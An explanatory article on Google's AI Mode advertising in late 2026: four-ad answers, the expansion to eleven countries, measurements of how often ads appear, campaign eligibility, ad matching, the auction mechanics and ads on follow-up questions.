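# Google's AI Mode in November 2026: up to four ads per answer and the push for Personal Intelligence

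## AI Mode and the arrival of ads in it

AI Mode is the part of Google Search that answers questions in prose, with links to web pages, and takes follow-up questions. *Google AI Mode With Four Ads* (Schwartz, 2026), published on 4 November 2026, includes a screenshot of an AI Mode answer with four ads under it. Answers had usually carried one or two ads, and occasionally three. *Google Pushing AI Mode Users To Add Personal Intelligence* (Schwartz, 2026), published two days later, shows a pop-up prompting people to turn on Personal Intelligence, an opt-in feature that lets Search use data from their Gmail, Photos and other Google apps. Both images came from Sachin Patel of the site Search Engine Watch, and both reports ran on Search Engine Roundtable, a search marketing trade site.

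AI Mode already had ads when the four-ad report came out. Google had announced a test of them about eighteen months earlier, in the United States only, and had extended them to ten more countries a week before the report.

### How AI Mode answers a question

In an ordinary Google search, the user types a few words, gets a ranked list of links, often with ads among them, and reads the linked pages. AI Mode returns generated prose instead. It has its own tab in Search, next to Images, Videos and Shopping (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining AI Mode*). People can also open it from the Google app, and can ask by typing, speaking, or uploading a picture or a PDF.

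AI Mode divides a question into subtopics and searches for all of them at the same time, across several data sources. Google's help page calls this method "query fan-out". A model from Gemini, Google's family of AI models, then combines the results into one answer with supporting links.

*A closer look inside AI Mode* (Marini, 2025), an article on Google's blog, gives the example of a user who wants things to do in Nashville at the weekend with friends. They love food and music, but would also like something calmer and off the beaten path. Probably no single web page matches all of that. Separate searches for restaurants, live music and less-visited neighbourhoods might each find something useful, and the model can combine the results into a plan.

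When Google's systems have too little confidence in a generated answer, AI Mode may show a set of web links instead. Google warns that AI Mode can misinterpret a page or miss its context, and advises people to check anything important in more than one place.

After getting an answer, the user can ask a follow-up without starting over, such as a request for something cheaper or for the same thing on Sunday. Each follow-up gives Google another chance to show an ad.

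AI Mode is different from an AI Overview, the AI-written summary that Google places at the top of some ordinary results pages. Google's systems decide when an Overview would help, and the usual links still appear underneath. Users open AI Mode to have a conversation, and they normally get a generated answer.

AI Mode grew out of the Overviews. By Marini's account, Google's researchers noticed that some people were trying to make Overviews appear but could not predict when one would. People were also asking longer and more complicated questions. Google put AI Mode into Labs, its programme for experimental features, in March 2025, and launched it in the United States about three months later. Marini's account is Google's own, so it naturally focuses on what users wanted and leaves out any commercial motive.

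Kerns (2026), in *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode*, reported at the end of August that some AI Overviews on desktop computers now open at full length, with a text box marked "Ask anything" at the bottom. Typing a question there starts an AI Mode conversation. Before the change, users saw the box only if they clicked "Show more". They can now enter AI Mode, and see its ads, without selecting the AI Mode tab.

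Google announced at I/O, its annual developer conference, in May 2026 that AI Mode had passed a billion monthly active users worldwide, according to MediaPost's *Google 'Sponsored' Ads Emerge In AI Mode* (2026). A monthly count like this normally includes people who used the product once. The query figure is perhaps more informative. Google said query volume had more than doubled every quarter since launch, which over four quarters is more than a sixteenfold increase. Both figures are from May, and the current ones are presumably higher.

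### How Google earns money from a search ad

Google's search advertisers generally pay Google only when someone clicks their ad, whether or not that person then buys anything. The amount they pay for a click is called the cost per click.

Google can therefore earn more from search ads by getting more clicks or more money for each click. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) cites a filing by Alphabet, Google's parent company, showing that paid clicks rose 8% and cost per click rose 4% in the third quarter of 2026. Combined, those increases come to about 12%, which is also how fast Alphabet's search revenue grew that quarter.

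Showing more ads is one way to get more clicks. Google can do this by raising ad coverage, the share of searches that show at least one ad, or ad load, the number of ads on a search that has any.

Suppose ten people each ask AI Mode one question. Seven see no ads, one sees one, one sees two and one sees three. Coverage, the share of answers with ads, is 30%, and the average load, the number of ads per answer that has any, is two. If Google adds another ad to the answer that already has three, coverage stays at 30% and the average load rises to about 2.3. If it adds the ad to an answer that had none, coverage rises to 40% and the average load falls to 1.75, although the total is seven ads in both cases.

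The November screenshot shows how many ads an AI Mode answer can carry, but it can't be used to estimate what share of answers have ads. *Google AI Mode Shows Ads On 1 In 3 Commercial Keywords* (Southern, 2026) reported in July on an analysis that found text ads on nearly a third of commercial keywords, meaning search terms that suggest an interest in buying something. The share across all questions is very likely lower, because many questions have nothing to do with buying.

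A fourth ad under an answer adds to Google's revenue only if it gets a click that no other ad would have gotten, or replaces a cheap click with a more expensive one.

### From a US test to eleven countries

Google tried ads in AI Overviews before it tried them in AI Mode. The ads first appeared for mobile users in the United States on 3 October 2024. On 21 May 2025, Google extended them to desktop computers there and announced that it was starting to test ads in AI Mode (Google, 2025).

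In Google's example, a person asks how to build a website for a small business with limited resources. AI Mode would reply with a step-by-step guide, and Google might show an ad for a website builder, since that might be a sensible next step. Google said from the start that ads could appear below an answer or as part of it. Several existing types of Google campaign were automatically eligible, so advertisers did not need to create anything new. The test then ran only in the United States, on desktop and mobile, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Come To AI Mode & AI Overviews Desktop*.

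Public sightings began to attract attention about six months later. On 20 November 2025, Greg Sterling posted a screenshot of ads in AI Mode from a local search for heating and air-conditioning repair. Brodie Clark, a search consultant, then triggered some too and said Google was showing ads in AI Mode "for the first time ever". Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads In AI Mode Results In The Wild* (2025) published both sets of screenshots on 21 November and noted that more and more people had been seeing such ads over the previous several weeks.

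Clark was wrong about when the ads first appeared. A Google spokesperson told Engadget that they belonged to tests the company had been running for several months. Google also said it had no plans at that point to show them to more users, according to a same-day update to Engadget's *Google is testing ads in AI Mode* (2025). So ads had probably been appearing for months before outsiders took much notice. The four-ad layout may also be older than the first published screenshot of it, which establishes only the latest date Google could have started using it. Schwartz was openly unsure whether four ads were new, given that Google has officially shown up to four on ordinary results pages since 2016.

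The placements became more varied during 2026. In February Google announced a test of a format that shows shoppers which retailers sell a product, and said it was testing similar formats in other areas such as travel, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads New AI Mode Shopping Ad* (2026). Google announced more formats on 20 May in *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026).

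Around the same time, Juozas Kaziukenas, an entrepreneur in New York, asked AI Mode to recommend a coffeemaker and found a sponsored listing in the middle of the recommendations, whereas Clark's ads had been at the bottom. Other observers told MediaPost they thought such listings were becoming more frequent, though this was an impression rather than a count.

By the end of August, rows of shopping ads were appearing both inside and below answers, as screenshots in *Google AI Mode Inline Shopping Carousel Ads & Single Ad Unit* (Schwartz, 2026) show. *Google Testing Text Link Ads In Google AI Mode* (Schwartz, 2026) describes a test two weeks later of ads that looked like ordinary text links under a "Sponsored" label. These sightings are good evidence that Google had built each format and was showing it to someone, but poor evidence of how many people saw it. Some of the formats may never have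 left testing.

On 28 October 2026, Google announced its first large expansion of AI Mode ads to more countries. Shashi Thakur, the vice president in charge of Google's search ads, wrote in a blog post that the company was "scaling" them in Australia, Canada, India, Kenya, Malaysia, New Zealand, Nigeria, Pakistan, the Philippines and Singapore. Brazil, Mexico and the United Kingdom were among the places due to follow in the fourth quarter. *Advertisers in 10 more countries can't opt out of Google's AI Mode* (Rijo, 2026) quotes most of the post.

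Thakur made two claims in support of the ads. The first was that AI Mode queries are on average three times as long as traditional searches, which gives Google more information for matching people with businesses. The second was that Google has found in its research that people are comfortable with the ads, clicking sponsored and unpaid entries in product lists at similar rates.

The second claim covers only product lists, where every entry has a picture and a price or something similar to catch the eye. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries*, asked how the text links perform. The four ads in the November screenshot were text ads, so Thakur's comparison does not apply to them.

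Ads in AI Mode now run in eleven countries, about one in twenty of the more than 200 countries and territories that AI Mode had reached by October 2025. That share understates the expansion, because the eleven include the United States and India, which Google cited in May 2025 as examples of its biggest markets.

The ten countries were also fairly predictable. On 19 December 2025 Google had quietly edited a help page to extend ads in AI Overviews to eleven countries. PPC Land's *Google quietly expands AI Overview ads to 11 countries without fanfare* reported the change, and Rijo points out that the October list is the same except for Indonesia, which is missing. Google took about ten months to go from ads in Overviews to ads in AI Mode in those markets. If it keeps to that order, the countries where Overviews carry ads today are a reasonable guide to where AI Mode will carry them next, though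 the pattern is based on only one round of expansion outside the United States.

Bringing these ads to Brazil and Mexico would be a bigger step than bringing them to the United Kingdom, because most people in Brazil and Mexico search in Portuguese or Spanish. At the start of November, Google still listed English as the only supported language for these ads, as Rijo notes. None of the countries on either list is in the European Union.

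Google plans to add the three by 31 December 2026, but it is unconfirmed whether ads have already started to appear in any of them. AI Mode is already available in all three, as it was in the ten countries before them, so the change for users there is the addition of ads. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) described the October announcement as the end of an ad-free experience for people outside the United States.

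For American users, the same post instead announced multi-turn ads, which appear under answers to follow-up questions. In Sood's example, a person searches for a laptop, asks AI Mode to show only models under $1,000, and sees ads at that second step too. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Mode Multiturn Ads*, reports finding them while testing AI Mode on Friday 6 November, nine days after Thakur's post.

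## The four-ad answers and how common ads are

Patel's screenshot shows an answer about AI SEO, the business of getting a brand mentioned in AI-generated answers. A thin line, the word "Sponsored", an introductory sentence and four stacked text ads appear below the answer. *Google AI Mode gains a fourth ad slot below some answers* (Rijo, 2026) describes each ad. An agency called eintelligenceweb offers a free audit. HubSpot offers a tool for measuring a brand's visibility in AI search, free for 28 days. Yext offers a free scan that ranks a company against its competitors, and Siteimprove sells a platform for tuning web pages to AI answers. Every ad has a logo and the advertiser's name, two also have a picture, and none shows a web address.

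The "Ask anything" box for follow-up questions is directly under the fourth ad, so a user who reads to the end of the answer passes all four ads before typing again. The unpaid sources are in a side panel on the right. Three are visible: a page from SEO.ai (which sells AI SEO), a guide from Salesforce, and Google's guide to optimising for its generative features. A button reveals the rest.

Rijo points out that all four advertisers were selling help appearing in the kind of answer their ads sat beneath. The query may therefore be a poor guide to AI Mode in general. Firms that sell AI SEO probably pay closer attention to AI Mode than plumbers do, and most of the people who publish screenshots of it are search marketers, who look up search marketing.

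### Golf shoes, headphones and bed sheets

*Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows* (Rijo, 2026) describes two screenshots that the search consultant Glenn Gabe posted on 12 November from a conversation about FootJoy golf shoes. The answer describes a waterproof leather shoe and ends by asking the user about sizing, width and spikes. A sponsored block below those questions shows four product cards, one each from Dick's Sporting Goods, Golf Galaxy, Golf Headquarters and Worldwide Golf Shops. All four prices are discounted and range from $89.98 to $139.99. Google's heading presents the four as options from local retailers, but only two of the cards give a location, both in Bucks County, Pennsylvania.

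The source cards in this answer lead to entries in Google's Shopping Graph, its database of products, rather than to the retailer or reviewer pages one might expect. Clicking a card opens a product panel, where Gabe found more paid listings under the heading "Sponsored Stores". A count of the ads in the answer itself would miss these listings.

Rijo also mentions a second analyst, who counted four separate ad placements, or places where Google had put ads, in a single response. The figure of four appeared three times in just over a week, but it referred to a different thing each time. Patel's answer had four text ads in one block, and Gabe's had four product cards in one block. One placement can hold several ads, so an answer with four placements could carry four ads or, with four in each, sixteen.

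AI Mode showed blocks of four product ads before November. PPC Land describes two answers that Brodie Clark captured at the end of August. One, about headphones, had five ads, with a single Temu offer in the body of the answer and a row of four at the foot of the page from Teds Electronics, Target, MaxWarehouse and Best Buy. Two of the four cards in that row had a location marker for Atlanta, so local retailers also appeared before November. The other answer, about bed sheets, had a row of five products from three advertisers inside the text, and three of the five came from The Company Store.

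Clark did call the carousel's position new at the time. It was "now showing inline within the response for the first time", according to the post quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode With Inline Shopping Carousel Ads & Single Ad Unit*. The paid listings in product panels are older still. PPC Land dates the first sighting to 25 March, when a paid Gap listing appeared above an unpaid one for the same item from the same shop at the same price.

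### Was a fourth text ad new?

The stack of four text ads is therefore the only thing about the number of ads that might be new, and even that is doubtful because, as Schwartz pointed out, ordinary search has a four-ad limit. Google restated the limit when it redesigned the labels on its results pages, promising that people would "still never see more than four text ads in a grouping". The limit applies to each group, and an ordinary results page can have one group near the top and another at the bottom.

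AI Mode draws on many of the same campaigns as ordinary search, so Google could easily have applied search's four-ad limit to it from the beginning but seldom shown four ads. This is a reason to think four ads were always possible, but weaker evidence that anyone was seeing that many.

When Rijo wrote about the four-ad layout on 5 November, Google had not said whether it was a test or a lasting change, how many people were getting it, or in which countries. Neither Schwartz's report nor Patel's included a comment from the company. A week earlier, Alphabet had told investors that it would show ads to more AI Mode users and on more queries. A fourth ad under one answer is in keeping with that announcement, but the announcement was about how many users and queries get ads, not how many ads appear per answer.

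Even a large number of screenshots can't show how common ads are, because people post what surprises them. If nine in ten answers had two ads, almost nobody would post screenshots of them.

A large sample collected by software is much better evidence. SE Ranking, which sells search-tracking tools, checked 50,032 commercial keywords in AI Mode in the United States on 30 June 2026. It counted text ads but not product carousels, so its figures can be compared with Patel's screenshot. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Mode ads reach nearly 30% of queries* reported that text ads appeared on 14,733 of the keywords. Of those, 71.1% had two ads and 28.9% had one.

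The two shares add up to 100%, which leaves almost no room for answers with three or four ads. We can check this against a later SE Ranking article, *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (Deda, 2026), which gives a total of 25,243 ad appearances for the AI Mode study, or about 1.7 per keyword that had any. Answers with one and two ads in the stated proportions would account for about 25,208 of these. If the remaining 35 or so were all third ads, about one in 420 answers with ads would have had three.

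Schwartz's impression in November was that people would see "one or two ads, sometimes three". Either three had become more common since June, or Schwartz was looking at queries with more ads than SE Ranking's, or both. Still, a layout that hardly occurred in nearly 15,000 answers with ads was probably not routine in June, so the stack of four more likely than not dates from the second half of 2026. This conclusion rests on one day's data and would not hold if SE Ranking's software recorded only the first two ads in each block.

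### Adthena's ads per prompt

The other large dataset, from Adthena, which also sells ad tracking, seems at first to show many more ads per answer. *Google AI Mode ads* (Froggatt, 2026), a summary on the company's site, reports that Adthena recorded 35,892 ad items in AI Mode in the United States between 3 and 16 August, from 6,120 advertisers, on more than 11,000 prompts that triggered ads.

Dividing the ads by the prompts gives an average of at most about 3.3 ads per prompt, since there were "more than" 11,000 prompts. That is nearly twice SE Ranking's 1.7 from six weeks earlier. An average above three would suggest that four-ad answers are ordinary.

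But Adthena counted ads per prompt, which may differ from ads per answer. It collected the data over two weeks, and if it ran a prompt several times, it may have counted the ads from every run. With an average of two runs per prompt, 3.3 ads per prompt would mean about 1.6 per answer, very close to SE Ranking's number. Froggatt does not say how often the prompts ran.

The kinds of ad may differ too. Adthena's *Under the hood of Google AI Mode ads* shows that the company tracks product listings in AI Mode as well as text ads, and one carousel like the one for bed sheets adds five items. But Froggatt mostly discusses the August items as text ads that Google assembled from advertisers' stock headlines, so repeated runs may explain more of the difference than carousels do. Either way, the 3.3 can't be read as the number of ads a person would have seen under an answer in August.

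### How often an answer has any ads

The two companies differ much more on how often ads appear. SE Ranking found text ads on 29.45% of its keywords, while Adthena found ads on 5.8% of the US queries it tracked in AI Mode in the second quarter of 2026. Froggatt says Adthena tracked roughly 850,000 queries that quarter, though that total may include queries on other AI services.

Most of the gap probably comes from the choice of queries. SE Ranking picked keywords likely to trigger text ads, as Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Mode Ads Rarely Match The Sources It Cites* pointed out, so its 29.45% figure applies to that test set but would be far too high for searches in general. Adthena's list was evidently broader, since it included searches for brand names, which rarely brought up ads in AI Mode, and subjects such as legal services and banking, where Adthena saw no ads.

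The two figures would be compatible if one in five queries on Adthena's list showed ads as often as SE Ranking's keywords and the rest never did, which would make the overall rate about 5.9%. Timing may account for a little more of the gap, because Adthena's figure averages three months in which ads were probably becoming more common, while SE Ranking's comes from the last day of the same quarter.

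SE Ranking also sampled evenly across 20 subjects, with about 2,500 keywords in each, regardless of how often people search for them. Pets therefore count as much as healthcare, although the two have very different ad rates. Deda's article compares some of the AI Mode rates with those for ChatGPT, which SE Ranking tested on 23 July with nearly the same set of prompts.

| Subject | AI Mode, share with text ads | ChatGPT, share with an ad |
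|---|---|---|
| Entertainment and hobbies | 59.6% | 34.88% |
| Travel | 50.4% | 14.96% |
| Education | 50.0% | 14.18% |
| Finance | 44.7% | 15.21% |
| Business | 39.1% | 37.68% |
| Relationships | 29.8% | 12.76% |
| Technology | 29.4% | 28.76% |
| News and politics | 6.8% | 28.76% |
| Healthcare | 2.64% | 28.69% |

Pets had the highest share of keywords with ads in AI Mode, at 72.38%. An AI SEO query would presumably fall under business or technology, where between 30% and 40% of keywords had ads.

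The low rate in the healthcare row looks like Google's own caution, which suggests that coverage depends on more than advertisers' interest. ChatGPT showed ads on more than a quarter of the same kind of prompts, and SE Ranking classed only 5% of those ads as off-topic. According to PPC Land, Google had kept healthcare advertisers out of its AI answers since 2024 and confirmed a small US test of healthcare ads in AI Mode only in June 2026.

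The finance row seems to contradict Adthena, which saw no ads for banking, probably because the categories differ. Adthena's most visible advertisers in August included NerdWallet and LendingTree, which compare credit cards and loans, so it also found plenty of ads on questions about money, but outside the category it calls banking.

In SE Ranking's sample, the price of a click was the best predictor of whether a keyword had ads. Ads appeared for 24.33% of keywords costing advertisers less than $2 a click, 32.45% of those between $2 and $10, and 53.56% of those at $10 or more. Search volume made no comparable difference. Search Engine Journal cautions that SE Ranking gave neither the number of keywords in each price band nor a statistical model, so it has shown only a correlation. Many advertisers compete for expensive keywords, so AI Mode may simply have had more ads to choose from.

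### Is 29% a minimum?

SE Ranking says its 29.45% figure is probably a minimum, because the same query can show an ad in one session and none in the next. That inference depends on what the figure is meant to measure.

If 100 keywords each show an ad half the time, checking each one once would find ads on about 50 of them. That 50% is the right estimate for the share of answers with ads, though it is too low for the share of keywords that ever show ads, since all 100 can. Coverage is a share of answers, so variation between sessions is no reason to revise it upwards.

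SE Ranking has a commercial interest in the higher figure. Its *An AI Mode ads tracker* is a sales page for its tracking tool, and it uses the 29.45%, described as "likely a floor", to persuade advertisers that they need one. Adthena sells a similar product, which makes its 5.8% more credible, since a low figure does little for sales. Froggatt adds, though, that the range of ads "is growing fast".

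The August data give that some support. At the second quarter's pace, Adthena would run about 130,000 queries in a fortnight, and 5.8% of those is about 7,600. In August, it found ads on more than 11,000 prompts. But Froggatt doesn't say how many prompts Adthena ran that month, and the company may have run more than it did at the earlier pace.

Two other measurements fit the same pattern. *Google Ads Spotted in AI mode*, by the search analytics company SISTRIX, reported ads in "a very small percentage" of AI Mode responses when they first attracted attention in November 2025. In August 2026, Similarweb, which measures web traffic, put the share at nearly 30% of queries eligible for ads, and at 26% of ChatGPT responses, according to PPC Land. SE Ranking's figures were 29.45% for AI Mode and 25.94% for ChatGPT. The close match would be strong confirmation if the two companies collected their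 data independently.

A fair estimate is that about three in ten answers to shopping questions in the United States showed ads in the summer of 2026. For a question picked at random, Adthena's 5.8% is a better estimate, but it may still be too high, because companies that sell ad tracking have little reason to follow queries that no advertiser cares about.

Only Google knows how often ads appear in AI Mode. Advertisers can't measure it because Google Ads reports don't separate AI Mode from the rest of a campaign, and PPC Land notes that no public library records which ads ran inside AI answers.

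### Advertisers and cited sources

SE Ranking also checked whether answers cited the companies whose ads they showed. The advertiser's domain appeared among the cited sources in 11.53% of cases, and the exact page the ad linked to appeared in 1.95%.

The figure for pages means little by itself, because companies often build landing pages for their ads that they don't intend to appear in search results. The figure for domains is more informative, because it counts any page on the advertiser's site. It was only slightly higher in ordinary search, where 15.35% of advertisers' domains ranked for the keywords on which they had AI Mode ads.

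SE Ranking found that advertisers had no advantage in being cited over similar sites that had not advertised. It matched the sites on measures such as the number of links from other sites and their visibility in search. The effect of buying an ad can't be inferred from the 11.53% share alone, because nobody knows what the share would have been without the ads. Search Engine Journal notes that SE Ranking published few details of the comparison, so outsiders can't verify it, but the result is what one would expect if Google picks sources and ads separately.

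The overlap was even smaller in ChatGPT, at 3.63% of placements, perhaps partly because the ads there were less relevant. By SE Ranking's measure, about one in seven ads was no closer in topic to the question than a randomly chosen ad.

Patel's screenshot fits the general finding, since none of the three visible sources belongs to any of the four advertisers. The side panel showed companies whose pages Google's systems had drawn on, while the ads under the answer showed an almost entirely separate set of companies that had paid to appear.

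### Counts since 4 November

Only limited data has come out since the four-ad report. *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics* (Southern, 2026), published the next day, reports on a count of ads in AI Overviews, AI Mode and ChatGPT for the holiday season. The count covered five shopping categories and found the ads concentrated in two of them. Product carousels are best suited to shopping categories, so the count is a poor test of whether text ads for services now appear in groups of four. Repeating SE Ranking's June check with the same keywords would be a far better test.

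The number of ads per answer has become a less complete measure of what people see. *Google AI Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question* (Rijo, 2026) describes a conversation on 6 November in which sponsored carousels appeared after two separate turns, one of phones and one of phone cases. Someone who asks three questions and gets two ads each time has seen six ads. Google does not tell advertisers at which turn their ads appeared, so the number of ads per conversation is even harder to establish from outside than the number per answer.

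The average number of prompts in an AI Mode session more than doubled between January and October 2026, according to Similarweb data in *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* (Goodwin, 2026). AI Mode accounted for 6.8% of the searches in Similarweb's October dataset. If 5.8% of those AI Mode searches showed an ad, the rate Adthena found earlier, about four in every thousand searches would have been AI Mode searches with an ad. Even at SE Ranking's much higher rate, the number would be only about twenty.

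## How Google chooses ads for a conversation

Ads in AI Mode come from Google Ads, the system advertisers use to buy advertising from Google. If a shop that sells pool vacuum cleaners already runs an eligible type of campaign there, Google can consider its ad whenever a conversation seems relevant, and the shop doesn't have to request AI Mode. The ad then competes with those of other sellers.

### Which campaigns are eligible

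In May 2025, Google opened its test of ads in AI Mode to Performance Max, Shopping and some Search campaigns. In a Performance Max campaign, the advertiser supplies text, pictures and a goal, and Google's software decides where to show the ads across Google's services, including Search and YouTube. A Shopping campaign advertises individual products, using the retailer's list of items and prices. A Search campaign usually shows text ads to people whose searches match keywords the advertiser chose.

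Search campaigns qualified only if they used broad match, the loosest of three settings for how closely a search must match a keyword. Exact match limits an ad to searches with the same meaning as the keyword. Phrase match limits it to searches that include that meaning, and broad match also allows related searches. Google applies even exact match loosely. *Exact and phrase match keywords gain AI Mode ads in Google test* (Rijo, 2026) cites an exact match keyword built around "hypoallergenic" that triggered ads on thirteen searches that didn't contain that term.

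An advertiser can also get broad matching by turning on AI Max, which Google's *Get started with AI Max for Search campaigns* describes as a set of features within an ordinary Search campaign. AI Max can match ads to searches beyond the advertiser's keywords, or without using keywords at all. Ginny Marvin, Google's Ads Liaison, said on 26 May 2026 that broad match was enough to get into AI Mode, according to TechWyse's *Google Ads Liaison Ginny Marvin Clarifies AI Max, AI Search Eligibility*. Many advertisers had assumed they needed AI Max.

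Exact and phrase match keywords have since become eligible too. In early September, Anthony Higman, who runs the advertising firm ADSQUIRE, noticed ads in AI Mode from campaigns using these keywords, and Marvin called it "a small experiment". *Google Ads Exact & Phrase Match Eligible For AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) reported on 4 December that Google had confirmed the change was live. Google had added the change to a help page on 28 October, the day it announced ads in ten more countries. The announcement linked to the page but didn't mention the change.

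Under the new rule, exact and phrase match ads can appear only for searches with direct commercial intent. Google's example is "pool vacuum cleaners". If a shop has that phrase as an exact match keyword, its ad can appear when someone searches for it in AI Mode. To appear under a question about why a pool has turned green, the shop would need broad match, AI Max or one of the other campaign types. Google doesn't define direct commercial intent, so advertisers have to guess whether a search such as "best way to vacuum a pool" qualifies.

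### Matching an ad to a question and its answer

Google also gave the example of a person who asks why their pool is green and how to clean it. It appeared in the July 2026 version of the help page *About ads and AI Overviews*, which Google has since rewritten. In the example, the AI Overview suggests testing the water, removing debris or vacuuming. Although the person hasn't asked about a product, the question and answer together suggest that they might buy one, so Google can show ads for pool vacuum cleaners.

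Google shows ads with an Overview only if it detects commercial intent and has good ads that are relevant to the question. An ad inside the Overview must also be relevant to the answer. For example, an ad for pool paint might be relevant enough to the question but not to the answer if the Overview only discusses cleaning. Google therefore presumably needs at least a draft of the answer before it can finish choosing ads.

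Google says it requires broad or keywordless matching here because people ask long, complicated questions that advertisers are unlikely to have chosen as keywords. This is a fair point, since the pool shop could hardly list every way someone might describe green water. But it means Google now decides which questions are worth spending the shop's money on.

The page is about AI Overviews, and some of its rules don't seem to apply to AI Mode. For example, Google listed finance among the subjects on which it didn't show ads in Overviews, but SE Ranking found text ads on many finance keywords in AI Mode. The matching rule does apply to AI Mode. Marvin said on a Google podcast on 28 October that Google matches ads in its AI search to "both the query and the content of the AI response" (Rijo, 2026, *Google tells advertisers AI search queries now run 3x longer*).

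There is less evidence that Google also uses earlier parts of the conversation. That claim comes from "Ads in AI Mode", a sales document that Google circulated to marketers in August 2025. The trade magazine Ad Age, which was given the document, reported that Google would target ads using the query and the content of AI Mode's responses, as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Pitching AI Mode Ads To Advertisers*. The Keyword's *Google pitches keywordless ads in AI Mode ahead of Q4 launch* makes the broader claim that Google would use the entire conversation, not just the first query. But Oboh (2025), in *Google expands ad placements in AI Mode results* on the same site, explains this as reading the prompt and the generated answer, which may mean no more than what Marvin said later.

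According to Google's current help page, which Schwartz quotes, ads can appear when "a search or conversation has commercial relevance". So Google may consider the whole conversation when deciding whether to show ads, but it hasn't explained to what extent earlier messages affect which ads it picks.

Google may not need to consult the earlier messages directly. If someone asking about pool vacuums follows up with "anything cheaper?", those two words alone are useless for choosing an ad. But AI Mode's answer will probably name cheaper pool vacuums, and Google can match ads to the answer.

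### The auction

Several sellers may have ads that fit, so in ordinary search Google runs an auction each time someone searches, with separate auctions for different parts of the page. It gives each ad a score called Ad Rank and shows the ads in order of their scores. The score depends on the advertiser's bid, the most it will pay for a click, and on how useful and relevant Google considers the ad and the page it leads to. Google also considers extras such as a phone number in the ad, and context such as the user's location and device and the other results on the page.

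An ad also has to reach a minimum, the Ad Rank threshold. According to Google's *Ad Rank thresholds*, this minimum can vary with the search topic and the user's country and device. A page can therefore show fewer ads than it has room for, even when more advertisers want to appear.

Advertisers usually pay less than they bid. Google charges the minimum needed to clear the threshold and beat the Ad Rank of the competitor immediately below. If no competitor below has cleared the threshold, the advertiser pays only a reserve price.

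Google doesn't publish the full formula. In a simplified version from the marketing firm Digital Applied, Ad Rank is mostly the bid multiplied by a quality score. For each click, an advertiser pays the next advertiser's Ad Rank divided by its own quality score, plus one cent. The example below uses only bids, quality and the threshold, and leaves out the cent.

Five shops want to advertise pool vacuums under the same answer. All the numbers are invented, and the threshold is an Ad Rank of 10.

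| Shop | Highest bid | Quality | Ad Rank | Price per click, four places | Price per click, two places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $7.00 | 8 | 56 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| B | $10.00 | 4 | 40 | $7.50 | $7.50 |
| C | $5.00 | 6 | 30 | $4.00 | No ad |
| D | $4.80 | 5 | 24 | $2.40 | No ad |
| E | $6.00 | 2 | 12 | No ad | No ad |

Shop A needs an Ad Rank of 40 to stay ahead of B. Its quality is 8, so it pays $5.00, the lowest bid that reaches 40. B needs 30 to stay ahead of C, and because its quality is only 4, it pays $7.50. B made the highest bid of the five but comes second and pays the most. E bids more than C or D, but its ad isn't shown.

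With two places, C and D aren't shown. A and B pay the same as before, because C is still the next competitor in the ranking. Google's pricing rule doesn't spell out this case, but this is the natural reading. Going from two places to four therefore adds C at $4.00 a click and D at $2.40, but doesn't at first lower the price of the top two.

The result would be different if Google limited the ads by raising the threshold. ClickZ's *How Google Ads determines what you pay* gives an example in which five advertisers compete and the threshold keeps one off the first page. Suppose Google had shown only two pool vacuum ads because the threshold was 36. A would still pay $5.00, but B would have to reach 36 instead of C's 30, and would pay $9.00. Lowering the threshold to 10 would bring in C and D and cut B's price to $7.50. Only Google knows whether the fourth ad in Patel's screenshot came from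 an extra place, a lower threshold or just a fourth advertiser that qualified.

Extra places can also change how much it makes sense to bid. With only two places, B has to outrank C or get nothing, but with four, B could lower its bid and take third place at $6.00 a click or fourth at $3.00. B would benefit from this if the lower places got nearly as many clicks. A would benefit too, because it would then only have to beat C, at $3.75. So four places could reduce prices once advertisers had adjusted their bids.

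Google has confirmed that ads inside an AI Overview must win an auction, and that ads above or below one go through its existing auction system. It does not appear to have confirmed the same for AI Mode. It very likely uses the same or a similar auction there, since the ads come from the same campaigns and Google reports them together with its other top ads. But it could set different thresholds in AI Mode or give more weight to how well an ad fits the answer, and either would change which advertisers appear and what they pay.

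### Ads on follow-up questions

Schwartz's test on 6 November gives a close look at multi-turn ads in use, and Rijo later described the conversation in detail.

Schwartz began by asking which foldable phone to get. AI Mode listed five, among them Samsung's Galaxy Z Fold 8 at $1,599.99, Apple's iPhone Duo at $1,999 and Google's Pixel 11 Pro Fold at $1,649. It added a comparison table and asked, among other things, whether Schwartz used an iPhone or an Android phone. A sponsored block with four product cards appeared below that. Three were for Samsung Galaxy Z Fold 8 models priced from $1,599.99 to $2,199.99, and the other was for a 2025 Motorola Razr+, reduced to $599.99.

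These ads were relevant, but they didn't follow the answer closely. The Razr+ and Samsung's Fold 8 Ultra weren't among the five phones AI Mode listed, and neither the iPhone nor the Pixel had an ad. Samsung also took three of the four places. The auction example gives each shop only one place, so it's a better guide to text ads than to product cards.

Schwartz then typed "i love iphones, does the duo need a case?" AI Mode recommended getting one. It listed two from Apple, at $79 and $129, and named dbrand and Spigen as makers of tougher cases. A second sponsored block followed with four ads for cases, including a $45.99 vegan leather one from Vyrloom, bringing the conversation's total to eight ads.

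Multi-turn ads appeal to a company like Vyrloom because a conversation can turn to its products. Vyrloom would have had little reason to pay for a click from someone still choosing a phone, but that person's next question was about cases. AI Mode had encouraged the follow-up by ending its answer with questions, as it did in the golf shoe conversation.

The change from phones to cases doesn't prove that Google uses the whole conversation to choose ads, because the words "iphones", "duo" and "case" in Schwartz's second message would have been enough to cause it. A better test would be to mention something early on, such as a small budget, and see whether it still affects the ads once the answers have stopped referring to it. Data from connected apps can't explain the ads, because the screenshot shows a "Sign in" button, so Schwartz was evidently signed out.

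Schwartz also reported ads on the third and fourth follow-up questions. The published screenshot shows only the first two turns, so Schwartz's account is the only evidence for the later ads, though there's little reason to doubt it.

### What advertisers can control

The pool shop can't take a campaign out of AI Mode while keeping it in ordinary search. Rijo notes that American advertisers' Search, Shopping and Performance Max campaigns are automatically eligible for AI Mode, with no separate opt-out. Google had the same policy for AI Overviews, and also didn't let advertisers choose to appear only there.

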